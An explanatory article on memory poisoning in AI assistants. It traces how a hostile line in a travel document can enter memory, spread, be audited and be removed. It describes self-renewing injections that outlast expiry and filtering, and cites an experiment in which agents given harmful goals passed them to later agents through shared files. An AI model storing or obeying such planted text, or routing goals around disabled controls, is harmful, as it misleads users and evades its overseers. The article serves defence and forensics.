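ChatGPT's temporary chats are personalised by default, but users can choose an unpersonalised version. Notebookcheck found this choice on a free account in late August 2026. The personalised version prevents the travel document from changing memory, but a bad entry already in memory can still affect the conversation. It also puts the user's memories in the same context as the document, where hostile text might lead the assistant to reveal them. The unpersonalised version is safer for a document from an unknown sender.

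Saving a ChatGPT temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which can then add to memory. An employee who saves the chat to keep an itinerary could therefore let the supplier's content into memory. ChatGPT's locked chats have a similar weakness. They can read regular memory without adding to it, but OpenAI says that permanently unlocking one may make the full conversation available to memory. Claude users cannot convert an incognito chat into a regular one.

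When a user turns memory off for one chat, Claude saves nothing from that chat to memory, but it can still find the supplier in later chats by searching the transcript. Incognito chats can't be searched this way.

Copies that providers keep for safety are separate from memory and should rarely affect later answers. However, Google lets Gemini use the last 24 hours of a temporary chat as context, and OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations even with personalisation off. Some copies are also kept longer than usual. Retention rules that Anthropic published in 2025 allowed it to keep a chat for up to two years if its classifiers flagged a policy violation.

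The off switches also differ in what happens when the user turns memory back on. ChatGPT may draw on past chats again, possibly including those from the period when Memory was off. Claude does not add conversations held while memory was paused, but its old entries return. Claude's reset option permanently deletes those entries, including project memories, so the employee would lose the request for step-free access along with the entry about the supplier.

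The same problem can affect a company. In August, turning Claude's memory off for an organisation deleted every member's entries. By November, Anthropic kept the entries, and Claude could use them again if an owner turned memory back on. Members cannot view or delete entries while memory is off, so they need to delete the entry about the supplier before the owner turns it off. Some projects also keep using their own memory after that.

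### How entries outlast an expiry date

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has an expiry period for its memories. Expiry works best with a fixed date, such as a set number of days after an entry is first saved. If each use restarts the period, a frequently used entry can last indefinitely.

In the example, the supplier entry would then expire only after 140 consecutive sessions without a retrieval. At a 10% retrieval rate, the chance of such a gap after any given use is 0.9^140, or about 1 in 2.5 million. An entry recording a need for step-free access, retrieved in only 1% of sessions, has a 24% chance of expiring before its next use. Lin and colleagues warn that rules favouring recent or frequent use may preserve hostile entries and discard legitimate ones.

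Updating a memory can also extend how long it is kept. In some organisations that set a retention period for chats, Anthropic applies the same period to Claude's memory and deletes any entry that has not been updated within it. It can delete part of an entry and keep the rest, so adding a hotel to a travel topic does not necessarily renew the supplier line, but rewriting that line might. The period does not apply to project memory, which lasts until someone deletes the project or the project's own retention period ends.

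*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested hostile memory entries that renew themselves, using a web agent that ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash or GLM-4.7-Flash. In one version, the agent's memory was a window of recent text that dropped the oldest material when full. Ordinary injections disappeared as new text arrived. Self-renewing ones led the agent to reopen the hostile page during later tasks, which put a fresh copy of the injection in the window, and they remained there throughout more than 20 rounds.

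Another version searched a database of 3,000 entries, and the researchers worded the hostile entries to match many kinds of request. After 300 rounds of tasks chosen to lead the agent to hostile content, the database had accumulated about 240 hostile copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. About 23 of the 50 entries retrieved for an unrelated task were hostile. An employee gets far less exposure than this from one travel document.

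Neither version gave entries an expiry date, but renewal would probably make one ineffective, because each copy would count as new. The software could give each copy the expiry date of the entry it came from, much as MemLineage passes on an entry's untrusted status. That would not help if the agent had just reopened the page, because the text would come from outside again rather than from an existing entry. Blocking memory writes in that session would stop the renewal.

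Rewriting the memory made these attacks much less successful. They succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, about 12% when it stored reflections on its work, and 3% to 15% when it stored refined lessons. Yang and colleagues do not consider this an adequate defence, because an instruction that survives the rewriting can become a standing rule. They attribute the drop partly to the system filtering out wordy injections as noise. A one-line claim about a supplier gives the system less to filter out.

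### Ways around separation

An entry can leave its compartment when someone promotes it by copying it from private or project memory to a more widely shared one. Switching a ChatGPT project from project-only to default memory can do this to every chat in the project at once. Lin and colleagues describe MAPLE-Guard, a defence for shared agent memory that checks entries when they are saved, promoted and later used. The travel team may have a good reason to keep an unconfirmed supplier in its own notes, but that doesn't justify sharing the entry with the agent that pays invoices.

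Information can remain in ordinary files after a user changes a memory setting or deletes a chat. Gemini can save text files and code on a remote computer to complete tasks. Turning off "Keep activity", the setting that stores chats in the user's account, doesn't delete those files, so the user has to delete them in the task settings. In ChatGPT, a file saved to the Library remains after the chat that used it is deleted, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. On some plans ChatGPT's memory can draw on the Library, so if a user deletes a chat about a trip, a travel document saved from it may still be available to memory.

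Agents can use files this way without an outside attacker. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through their system prompts. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents passed those goals to later agents through shared files. To isolate such an agent, the operator has to separate its folders as well as its memory.

### Why code should enforce the boundary

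Telling a model to ignore memories from other projects is a weak form of separation, because the hostile text is already in its context. Microsoft recommends that deterministic software control access to memory, since prompts alone are not a reliable boundary. Lin and colleagues write their scoped-retrieval requirement as

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}.

Here R is the set of entries the system returns for a query q, M is the whole memory, and π is the user, agent or other party making the request. Every returned entry m must list π in its scope. If the supplier entry's scope does not include the payment agent, the system never passes the entry to that agent's model, however relevant it looks.

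The software can keep users' memories separate at several points. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, an experiment with synthetic users in which a shared search returned one user's entries to another. Splitting the store by user, filtering by owner, and checking ownership after the search each prevented this.

Yang and colleagues tried three prompt-based defences, and each lowered the attack success rate by only 10 to 15 percentage points, leaving it above 60%. One defence placed markers around web content and told the model not to follow any instructions between them. But the prompt put retrieved memories outside the markers, so the rule did not cover a hostile instruction once the agent had stored it.

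### The cost in repetition and planning

OpenAI says memory lets users pick up where they left off and spend less time repeating themselves. Each of these limits reduces that benefit. An employee who needs step-free access and travels once a quarter would have to mention it before every trip if memories expired after 28 days, or in each new project if memory were project-only.

The employee can avoid some repetition by writing lasting needs into instructions, which do not depend on the assistant deciding what to save. Claude applies profile preferences even in incognito chats, and Gemini keeps saved instructions until the user deletes them. ChatGPT projects use only their own instructions, so the employee would have to add the request to each project. For facts that may change, such as an approved supplier, the software could recheck an old entry instead of deleting it. Microsoft recommends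 rechecking a memory whenever an assistant retrieves it, because an entry that was safe to store can become outdated or misleading.

Temporary modes work only if the user remembers to turn them on in time, which in ChatGPT and Claude means before sending the first message. Someone who receives the travel document after half an hour of planning a trip would need to start a new temporary chat, explain the trip again and open the document there. Many people will open it in the existing chat, where only an automatic control such as the write block can still keep the supplier out of memory.

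## What must be logged to trace a bad memory to its source?

To trace a bad memory, an investigator needs a record of every change to memory, what the assistant was reading at the time, and every later use of the entry. Suppose the employee's company discovers in April that it has paid the fraudster. Its security team must answer six questions, and it needs particular log fields for each.

| Question | What the log needs to hold |
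|---|---|
| What changed? | The entry's number, and its text before and after the change |
| When? | The time of the save, and of the conversation behind it if the software saved later |
| In which session? | The session number and the user's account |
| From which source? | The document or page, its version and hash, and any parent entries |
| Who or what approved it? | The rule or person that allowed the save, and the text the prompt displayed |
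| Which answers and actions used it? | Each retrieval, with the answer or action that followed |

Some of these fields also appear in an entry's source label, which describes only the current version and may be deleted with the entry. A log keeps earlier versions and can remain after the entry is gone. Microsoft also recommends recording attempts to access memory. If a refused save is logged, the team could discover a hostile document before another user's assistant saves something from it.

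### Tracing the supplier payment

This invented log continues the example of the travel document.

| Event | Time | Session | What happened | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 10:12 | 118 | The assistant opened the travel document, version 4 | Employee's request |
| 2 | 3 March, 10:14 | 118 | It saved entry 52, an excerpt from the document | Nobody |
| 3 | 3 March, 10:14 | 118 | It saved entry 53, which names the approved supplier, from entry 52 | Nobody |
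| 4 | 17 March, 09:30 | 188 | It retrieved entry 53 and recommended the firm | Not needed |
| 5 | 24 March, 15:05 | 223 | It saved entry 71, a list of travel preferences, from entry 53 and others | Nobody |
| 6 | 2 April, 11:20 | 268 | It retrieved entry 71 | Not needed |
| 7 | 2 April, 11:21 | 268 | It paid the firm's invoice | Employee |

The team starts with the payment and works backwards. Just before paying, the assistant retrieved entry 71, which came from entry 53. Entry 53 came from entry 52, an excerpt from version 4 of the travel document. The document's editing history shows which outside account added the line.

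Next, the team works forwards from entries 52 and 53 to find everything else those entries affected. The team finds the recommendation of 17 March, so it should also check whether the employee booked anything because of it.

A search for entry 53 alone would miss the payment, because by then the assistant was using entry 71. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, compares snapshots of memory from before and after the attack to identify the original poisoned entries. It then measures persistence, where the assistant later retrieves one of these entries, separately from propagation, where a later save copies the poison into a new or previously harmless entry.

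### Why a log of writes is not enough

If the log held only events 2, 3 and 5, the team would know how the supplier got into memory but not which answers it affected. Any of the 150 sessions from 119 to 268 could have used it, but with the retrieval records the team can narrow these to two.

A retrieval record shows that an entry was in the model's context, not that it changed the answer. An agent like Hermes loads its memory at the start of every session, so it would have a retrieval record for all 150. Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support, since a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything.

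An investigator can test whether a memory entry influenced an action by rerunning the task without the entry and seeing whether the action changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that this takes one replay for each retrieved memory. Reading the entries instead may not be enough. In the paper's example, one memory looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks ordinary but supplies a malicious payment address, and only neutralising the second changes the harmful action. *MemAudit* (2026) combines this kind of test with a search for structural anomalies in memory, and ranks the suspicious entries after someone has noticed harm.

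### Auditing a log with NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, an after-the-fact auditor that reconstructs the path from an untrusted source to an action.

1. From the log, it builds a graph of what the agent read, stored, retrieved and did. It keeps the origin of each stored item, so the graph can connect separate sessions.
2. For each sensitive action, such as a sent email, it compares the details of the action with the untrusted text, looking for shared words and similar meaning.
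3. If it finds no match, it removes or alters the untrusted text and uses a language model to assess whether the agent would still have taken the action. This can reveal text that changed the agent's choice of tool without appearing in the tool call.

In one test case, an agent using Mem0 stored a confidential revenue forecast and included it in a report three days later. NeuroTaint connected the two sessions. FIDES, which tracks information within a session, had no record of the source by then.

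Cai and colleagues tested both systems on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Of the paths NeuroTaint flagged, 92.1% were real (its precision, P), and it found 93.5% of all the real paths (its recall, R). The usual combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.928.

FIDES scored 0.522. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because the researchers built the benchmark around the three kinds of information flow it was designed to find. The audit averaged 0.25 seconds per unit of the agent's run.

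NeuroTaint needs a very complete log, including the model's intermediate reasoning and every memory operation. It also leaves the user to decide whether a path is harmful.

### What Microsoft 365 Copilot records

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds an event to the organisation's audit log when a memory changes. Security analysts can combine the event's MemoryUpdated field with other data in Defender, Microsoft's threat-detection product, and Sentinel, its log-analysis service. Microsoft did not specify in its announcement whether the field holds the memory's text or its source. The company describes full traceability as a goal, from the source document to the memory's effect on later answers.

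The general audit record for each Copilot interaction contains more information. The table compares the team's questions with the fields in Microsoft's documentation as of February 2026. That documentation does not list MemoryUpdated and may predate it.

| Question | What the Copilot records offer |
|---|---|
| What changed? | MemoryUpdated marks a change, but its contents are undocumented |
| When, and in which session? | The user, the time, the application and the identifiers of the messages |
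| From which source? | The files, emails and other items Copilot accessed, with a flag if it detected an injection in one |
| Who or what approved it? | No documented field |
| Which answers and actions used it? | No documented record of the memories Copilot retrieved |

To trace the supplier entry, an analyst could look for an interaction close to the time the memory changed and find the travel document among the files Copilot had accessed. The documented fields do not include a file's version, so the analyst would have to check the time against the document's editing history to work out which version Copilot read. If Copilot read five files in that interaction, any of them could be the source. The injection flag might not help, because screens can miss a plain statement like this one.

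The log does not contain the text of the conversation. TechInformed reports that, under Microsoft's playbook for investigators, published in June 2026, they must get the text of prompts, responses and memories from eDiscovery, a tool for legal searches, or DSPM for AI, which monitors how an organisation's data is used with AI. Microsoft (2026) recommends first establishing who used Copilot and when, then examining what it accessed, and only then assessing alerts in that context.

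Investigators should collect the memory's text early. According to Collab365's *Microsoft releases guide for collecting Copilot data in eDiscovery searches*, the legal holds that preserve other data during an investigation do not cover memories.

Audit (Standard) includes auditing of Microsoft's own AI applications, which needs no extra setup if auditing is already on. Microsoft says administrators must enable a connector before the data reaches Defender. The playbook's full workflow also requires Defender and Sentinel licences. Microsoft says the memory features depend on licensing but doesn't name the licence that MemoryUpdated requires.

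Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) gives a limit of 365 days for organisations with an E5 licence. Under the default, the record of a memory saved on 3 March would expire on 30 August, even if the memory was still in use.

A missing record is also weak evidence that nothing happened. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a fault, since corrected, that left details of some SharePoint files out of Copilot's audit records.

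### Searching for prepared links

Microsoft's hunting queries for recommendation poisoning look for prefilled links instead of changes to memory. They find links to assistants such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude in which the prompt contains a word like "remember", "trusted" or "cite". Microsoft published three versions:

- The email query finds messages that contain such a link.
- The Teams query does the same for chat messages.
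- The click query identifies users who opened such a link, but only for customers who have Safe Links, Microsoft's link-checking feature, switched on.

The queries cover a week, and analysts can extend them to 30 days. A match in email or Teams shows that someone received a link, and a match in the click data shows that someone opened one. Either way, the analyst still has to check whether the assistant saved anything. Some matched links will be harmless, such as one that prompts an assistant to cite its sources.

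None of the queries would find the travel document, because its line is in the text of a file. They also miss links that use different words and website buttons that never passed through email or Teams. Microsoft suggests running the same search on web proxy logs and browser history, which could catch those buttons.

### What a hash chain proves

A log is of little use if the person under investigation can edit it. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each event depends on the event and on the fingerprint before it:

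hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

Here eᵢ is the text of event i, H is the function that produces the fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of text in order. Suppose someone changes event 3 in the supplier log so that the entry appears to come from the employee's own message. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Event | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
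| 1. Document opened | a41f | a41f |
| 2. Entry 52 saved | 9c02 | 9c02 |
| 3. Entry 53 saved | e7d8 | 3b60 |
| 4. Entry 53 retrieved | 51ca | d917 |

Changing event 3 alters its fingerprint and every later one. An auditor who kept a copy of "51ca" can see that the log no longer matches. Without an outside copy, someone with full access could recalculate the whole chain without being detected. A digital signature also prevents this if that person does not have the signing key.

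The chain cannot reveal an event that the software never logged, and it cannot show whether a logged statement is true. For example, it can prove that the assistant saved the line about the approved supplier on 3 March, even though purchasing never approved the firm.

Wang and colleagues found that few research systems report any protection of this kind. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes how one that does, an agent memory system called HOM-AIMOS, records changes. HOM-AIMOS gives each memory a weight between 0.1 and 3.0, which affects how often the agent retrieves it, and adjusts the weight as evidence of the memory's usefulness arrives. It does not delete individual memories. Every adjustment has a signature covering the memory, the old weight and the new one. Each search also produces a signed receipt listing the memories it returned, which a log of writes would not show.

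In Saidi's tests, the software rejected all seven kinds of unauthorised change and detected all four kinds of tampering with stored records. Across 20 signed changes, the median time was 4.9 milliseconds and storage was about 966 bytes per change, so a thousand changes would take up roughly a megabyte.

HOM-AIMOS also keeps suspected poison but gives it a signed label that later evidence can reverse. In a test with 100 questions and 500 poisoned passages, poison was among the top five results for 94 questions when the system ignored the labels and for none when it used them. Accuracy under attack rose from 40% to 65%. But Saidi had calibrated the detector on the same 100 questions. The detector looks for several passages from one session that share an unusual opening, so it would probably not flag a single line about a supplier.

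A later version lets outsiders check this evidence without access to the database. *MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026) reports that two separately written checking programs agreed on all 72 test cases. Outsiders must get the system's trusted key fingerprint separately from the evidence, because an attacker who replaced both the evidence and the key could present a consistent but false history. Nobody has yet independently replicated Saidi's experimental results.

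### Privacy and access to the log

A log that copies the text of memories creates a second store of personal information. If the employee deletes an entry about a health condition, the log may still contain a copy, and an append-only design makes that copy hard to remove. The replays and NeuroTaint's audit require storing even more data, because they depend on whole conversations. Wang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy among the field's open problems.

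The software can log a hash of the entry instead of its text. Investigators can then confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but they cannot recover the wording of a deleted entry. An ordinary hash also protects short entries poorly, because anyone with the log can hash a guess such as "has a nut allergy" and see whether it matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

Copilot stores the audit log separately from the text of conversations, which limits what each administrator can read. Microsoft requires anyone searching Copilot data to belong to the eDiscovery Manager role group. The audit log can still be revealing on its own, because it includes the names of the files that Copilot opened.

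Individual users have far fewer ways to trace a bad memory. Microsoft offers its queries to security teams, and advises ordinary users to look through their saved memories, delete any they don't remember creating, and ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. The explanation may be wrong, because the model writes it from the same context that produced the recommendation and may have no record of the original document. Deleting the entry can destroy the user's only evidence, so someone who finds an unfamiliar supplier in memory should first copy the text and any date shown, and look for the conversation in which it appeared.

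## How is a poisoned memory removed, and what stays behind?

Deleting a poisoned entry removes only one copy of it. When the assistant paid the fraudster, it was using a list of travel preferences (entry 71) derived from the original supplier entry (53). The supplier's name may also remain in the old chat, the search index and the backups.

### The order of work after a compromise

Suppose the company discovers the fraudulent payment on 10 April. Someone should call the bank immediately, because a transfer becomes harder to recover with time. The security team can then deal with the memory in this order:

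1. **Stop further writes and risky actions.** The team turns off saving, including any background process that rewrites memory, and withdraws the assistant's permission to pay or send messages. It first checks that the off switch will not delete existing entries.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** It copies the memory, the log, the old chat and version 4 of the travel document before anyone changes them.
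3. **Find the entry.** The log leads back from the payment to entries 71, 53 and 52.
4. **Find what came from it.** The team lists every entry, answer and action that depended on these three, and checks which other employees' assistants read the document.
5. **Repair the memory.** It also removes the line from the travel document, or the assistant may save it again.
6. **Test the repair.** In a new session, a tester asks which supplier the company has approved, then asks for help with a trip without mentioning suppliers.
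7. **Deal with actions already taken.** Repairing memory does not cancel a booking or recall an email, so someone has to contact the people affected.

The team restores saving and payments only after the test.

If there is no usable log, the team can trace the poisoned text from a wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAGForensics, a tracing system for knowledge bases. It takes the question that was answered wrongly, retrieves the most relevant texts and identifies the ones responsible. It repeats this until the top results contain no poisoned text. Examining every text in the knowledge base would take far more computation and could flag more harmless texts.

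This method finds only the texts behind errors that someone has noticed. If the fraudster also planted a false hotel recommendation, a search that starts from the supplier question could miss it. Lin and colleagues cite RAGForensics as evidence that tracing is feasible in a fixed collection of documents. But an assistant's memory keeps changing, and the search might find entry 71 without showing that it came from the travel document.

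An individual user can follow a shorter procedure. After copying the suspicious entry and its date, they should delete or correct every entry that mentions the supplier. They should also delete the old chat and any file the assistant saved from it, keeping a copy elsewhere. They can then ask for travel firms in a new chat and check the memory list again. If the product keeps a version history, as ChatGPT does for some users, they can also restore an earlier version.

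### Four repairs for the supplier entry

Suppose entry 71 also contains the employee's need for step-free access, and the employee has saved other preferences since 3 March.

| Repair | Is the supplier gone from memory? | What the employee loses | What can stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete entry 53 | No, entries 52 and 71 remain | One entry | The old chat, indexes, caches and backups |
| Delete entry 52 and everything derived from it | Yes, if the record of sources is complete | The whole list of preferences, including step-free access | The old chat, indexes, caches and backups |
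| Roll back to just before the save on 3 March | Yes | Everything saved since then | The old chat, caches and later snapshots |
| Delete the same entries, then rebuild entry 71 from its clean sources | Yes, if the record of sources is complete | Little, if the clean sources still exist | The old chat, indexes, caches and backups |

Rebuilding preserves the most, but it requires a record of what each entry came from. Rolling back doesn't require that record, so it suits cases where the team knows when the trouble began but not which entries it affected. With either repair, the team also has to delete or exclude the old chat.

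### Asking the assistant to clean its own memory

The easiest way to remove a poisoned memory is to ask the assistant to do so. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 310 cases on 24 combinations of two agents, four memory systems and three models. In each case, the agent encountered hostile content during an ordinary task. If it stored the content, the researchers made two copies of the poisoned memory. They used one to check whether the entry caused harm in a later task and the other to test the removal.

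The repair request was the same in every case and did not identify the bad entry. A repair succeeded only if the hostile meaning was gone and every required harmless memory remained. On average across configurations, agents removed the hostile meaning in 86.3% of poisoned cases and kept all the required harmless memories in 62.5%, but did both in only 56.1%. Agents more often deleted too much than too little.

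The results depended heavily on the combination of agent and memory system. With a system called A-MEM, OpenClaw made a complete repair in 88% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, while Hermes did so in 21% to 49%. Each case ran once per configuration. A model judged the outcomes, and its verdicts matched those of two human annotators on about 91% of a sample.

A user who names the supplier would probably get better results than these agents did with a general request. The user should still copy the whole memory list beforehand and compare it with the list afterwards, because an assistant that removes the supplier may also remove the request for step-free access.

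### What survives in derived entries

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model could still reveal deleted information. They gave an agent a made-up secret code, built a summary from its memory and then deleted the original record. A matched agent went through the same steps without receiving the code, so any difference between the two came from the earlier exposure rather than guessing.

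When the researchers asked for the code directly, Qwen2.5-7B gave it in about two-thirds of cases after the deletion, while the matched agent never did. The summary was a word-for-word copy of the records, so this rate measures how often the model repeats text still in its memory. It does not show how often an ordinary summary would preserve a secret.

In another test, no complete copy of the code survived, but the memory still contained its three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. A fraudster's account number could survive in the same way if one entry held the bank code and another held the rest.

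In these tests, deleting every summary that drew on the original record, and rebuilding those summaries from the remaining records, prevented any recovery of the deleted content. But the benchmark tracked sources perfectly, which a real product may not do. A filter that refused to save the exact code again stopped it from returning to memory but did not affect copies already there.

Some replies in the tests contained the secret in a part that the scoring program did not read, so the program wrongly counted them as failures to recover it. A tester checking a repair should therefore read the full replies, and should ask about the supplier's account details as well as its name.

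Derived entries can do damage even when they do not repeat the original text. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied an agent that wrote reusable skills, short pieces of advice based on its completed tasks. The agent used these skills to write later ones, so bad advice could spread. Nobody planted the bad advice, but removing it is similar to removing a poisoned procedure.

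The agent's success rate on 50 terminal tasks peaked at 62.3% in the third round and fell to 50.0% in the fifth, when it had 179 skills. The researchers then compared two cleanups:

| Cleanup | Success rate | Part of the 12.3-point loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 0 points |
| Remove the eight harmful source skills | 51.7% | 1.7 points |
| Remove the source skills and all their descendants | 56.7% | 6.7 points |

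The second cleanup relied on knowing exactly which skills came from which. The sample is small, with three attempts at each task, so a gain of 1.7 points means two or three more successes in 150 attempts. Shang and colleagues conclude that no later cleanup can restore the lost performance, but they did not try going back to the library saved after the third round. Doing so should restore most of the lost performance, though it would also remove the 74 skills added since.

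Entries derived from a poisoned memory can also keep spreading after the original is removed. In *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that write their own skills, researchers withdrew the attacker's original skills after the first round. The infection rate still rose to 68% with the Qwen3 model and by about 5 points, to 29.4%, with Gemma4. This happened only when agents copied the infected skills and could retrieve the copies later, so disabling retrieval during a cleanup would help contain the spread.

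### Rolling back without restoring deleted data

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built an undo function for an agent's whole memory. It works in four steps:

1. Each time the agent writes to memory, the software saves a snapshot of everything in it, with a short description of what changed.
2. The user asks in ordinary language to go back, for example to before the travel document.
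3. The software searches the descriptions by wording and meaning, ranks the likely versions and selects one.
4. It makes that version the active one, and the agent can then read nothing saved later.

The researchers tested whether agents that had already seen later updates could, after a rollback, answer questions and summarise the history as if those updates had never happened. ChronoMem did this substantially better than systems that relied on prompting or retrieval alone.

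A snapshot taken one write too late would still contain the supplier, so a product should show the user a version's date and contents before restoring it. ChronoMem does not reverse effects outside the memory, so the fraudster would keep the money.

Rolling back can also undo a deletion the user wanted. Suppose that on 20 March the employee deleted an entry about a health condition. The snapshot from 3 March still contains that entry, so an ordinary rollback would remove the supplier entry but restore the health one.

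The rollback requirement that Lin and colleagues propose rules this out. In symbols, it is

L(rollback(M_t, t₀)) = P_t(L(M_t₀)).

M_t is the current memory, M_t₀ is the memory at the earlier time t₀, and L is the part of memory that the assistant can use. P_t removes anything that today's deletion and access rules no longer allow. The software therefore restores the old memory and removes the health entry before letting the assistant read the result. It must also apply later access changes, so that a colleague who left the travel team in March does not regain access to its notes.

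The list of deletions has to be stored outside the snapshots, or restoring an old snapshot would also restore an old list. The list can contain entry numbers instead of the deleted text. It must also cover anything derived from those entries, since a summary may repeat the health condition. The list can also stop entries 52, 53 and 71 from returning if an administrator later restores a backup from mid-March.

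Snapshots are a privacy problem because deleting the health entry doesn't remove it from earlier snapshots. The evidence copies from step 2 have the same problem. The team should keep only the material related to the supplier, restrict who can open it and set a date for deleting it.

### Rebuilding only what the entry affected

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more selective repair. The software builds a graph of what the agent read, concluded, did and saved. It uses the graph to find everything that depended on a faulty memory, but keeps any result that also has independent support. It deletes the faulty memory, disables entries derived from it that have no other support, and reruns only the steps needed to correct the last answer.

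The main test had 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, all run on GPT-4o. The faulty memories were poisoned, out of date, taken from another user or distorted by a summary. The researchers checked whether a repair lasted by repeating the user's last request in a fresh session with the repaired memory.

All figures except the model calls are percentages. The third column combines the first two to give the share of all cases in which the answer was corrected and stayed correct.

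| Repair | Answer corrected | Error returned, if corrected | Corrected and remained correct | Harmless memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7 | 19.7 | 33 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories the agent retrieved | 34.0 | 43.1 | 19 | 78.9 | 4.1 |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77.3 | 12.1 | 68 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3 | 26.6 | 63 | 100 | 5.7 |
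| Dependency-guided repair, rerunning nearly every step | 84.0 | 7.1 | 78 | 100 | 24.0 |

Dependency-guided repair corrected the most answers immediately, but letting a model decide produced slightly more lasting repairs. Rerunning nearly every step worked best but took about four times as many model calls as the selective version. The extra calls are reasonable after a fraudulent payment, though perhaps not for a wrong hotel preference. Most of the recurring errors involved outdated memories, where errors returned in 78.1% of corrected cases.

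On a second set of 50 cases, most of which had several poisoned memories, the selective repair corrected 68.0% of answers, compared with 54.0% for the next best method. The error returned in 5.9% of the corrected cases. Each configuration ran only once. The faulty memories were identified for the software in advance, so the test did not cover finding them.

It also provides little information about cleaning up derived entries. In the main test, the software classified 141 of 143 derived memories as still having trusted support, and it disabled none. Its rule is lenient, because one source not known to be faulty is enough to keep an entry. Entry 71 came partly from things the employee really said, so under this rule it would probably stay in use with the supplier still in it. A team should check each statement in such an entry separately.

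Rerunning a step can cause new harm if it acts on the outside world. For example, repeating the travel task could pay the invoice a second time. Wang and colleagues therefore require a tool that can be reset or whose effects can be reversed. A team without such a tool should block payments and messages while the software reruns steps.

### Copies in files, caches and backups

A deleted entry can disappear from the memory list but remain on disk. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, gave Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then used its delete function on every memory that matched. No active memory mentioned the secrets afterwards, but all three were still in its files. Mem0's history database stores the text of deleted memories by design, and the search index's database also retained copies.

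Some systems save time by storing the model's processed form of earlier text in a cache, which can be harder to inspect. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which reusing such a cache led to different decisions than reprocessing the same visible text, because the cache carried information from its earlier context. After a repair, the software should therefore discard cached results that depended on the supplier entry, along with any pending plans.

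Ameur and colleagues also built LinEra, the system mentioned earlier that makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. It calculates each entry's encryption key from the keys of the entries and messages it was derived from. When a user deletes a source, the software permanently loses the ability to calculate that source's key and therefore the keys of all entries derived from it. Copies that nobody can find, such as those in old backups, also become unreadable. If the team deleted the travel document this way, it would not have to locate entries 52, 53 and 71 first.

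The researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, had Qwen2.5-7B write the memory and then deleted the messages containing the secrets. A simulated attacker received every file and the current keys:

| Deletion method | Secrets that leaked, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each entry | 67 |
| LinEra, counting only the three most similar items as sources | 13 |
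| LinEra, counting everything the model saw as a source | 0 |

Separate keys made the deleted messages unreadable, but the model had already copied most of the secrets into other entries. In the 13 leaks under the narrower version of LinEra, the attacker learned the secret's topic but not the exact code.

Deleting the encryption keys also makes rollback safer, because an old backup of the health entry would be unreadable. Investigators would lose access to the poisoned entries too, so they need to copy them before the keys are deleted.

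### The cost of broad summaries

Counting everything the model saw as a source erases many harmless entries. If a user deletes a random share p of their messages, an entry that drew on f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f.

If a user deletes 1% of their messages, an entry based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 180 has a 16% chance. A summary can easily depend on that many messages, because a model that summarises a whole session also reads earlier summaries, which drew on sessions before that.

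This explains the gap noted earlier between whole-session summaries and entries written from four messages at a time. The researchers also measured the effect of rebuilding the lost entries and of deleting more messages. The answer score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

| | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages behind an entry | 181.5 | 3.8 |
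| Entries erased after deleting 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after deleting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rebuilding the lost entries | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after deleting 10% | 2.0 | 26.6 |

The scores after deletion cover only questions whose supporting messages survived, so they measure accidental loss. Rebuilding restored quality in both cases, but the model had to rewrite 169 sessions in one and only 57 short passages in the other. Shorter passages also gave better answers before any deletion. However, with shorter passages the model copied the exact secret into an entry more often, for 68 of the 71 secrets compared with 60, which is a drawback for products without this kind of encryption.

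Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages by default, which is enough to cause the same problem. In a test with 60 messages, deleting the messages that contained secrets left only 3 of 130 memories. Removing one poisoned document from such a memory could also delete nearly everything saved after it, unless the software rebuilds the lost entries.

The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger models may copy more or less than these did. The encryption also cannot remove a claim that came from a second source. If the fraudster also sent an email naming the same supplier, entries based on that email remain readable after the team deletes the travel document, and the assistant can keep recommending the supplier.

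## What controls do consumer assistants ship?

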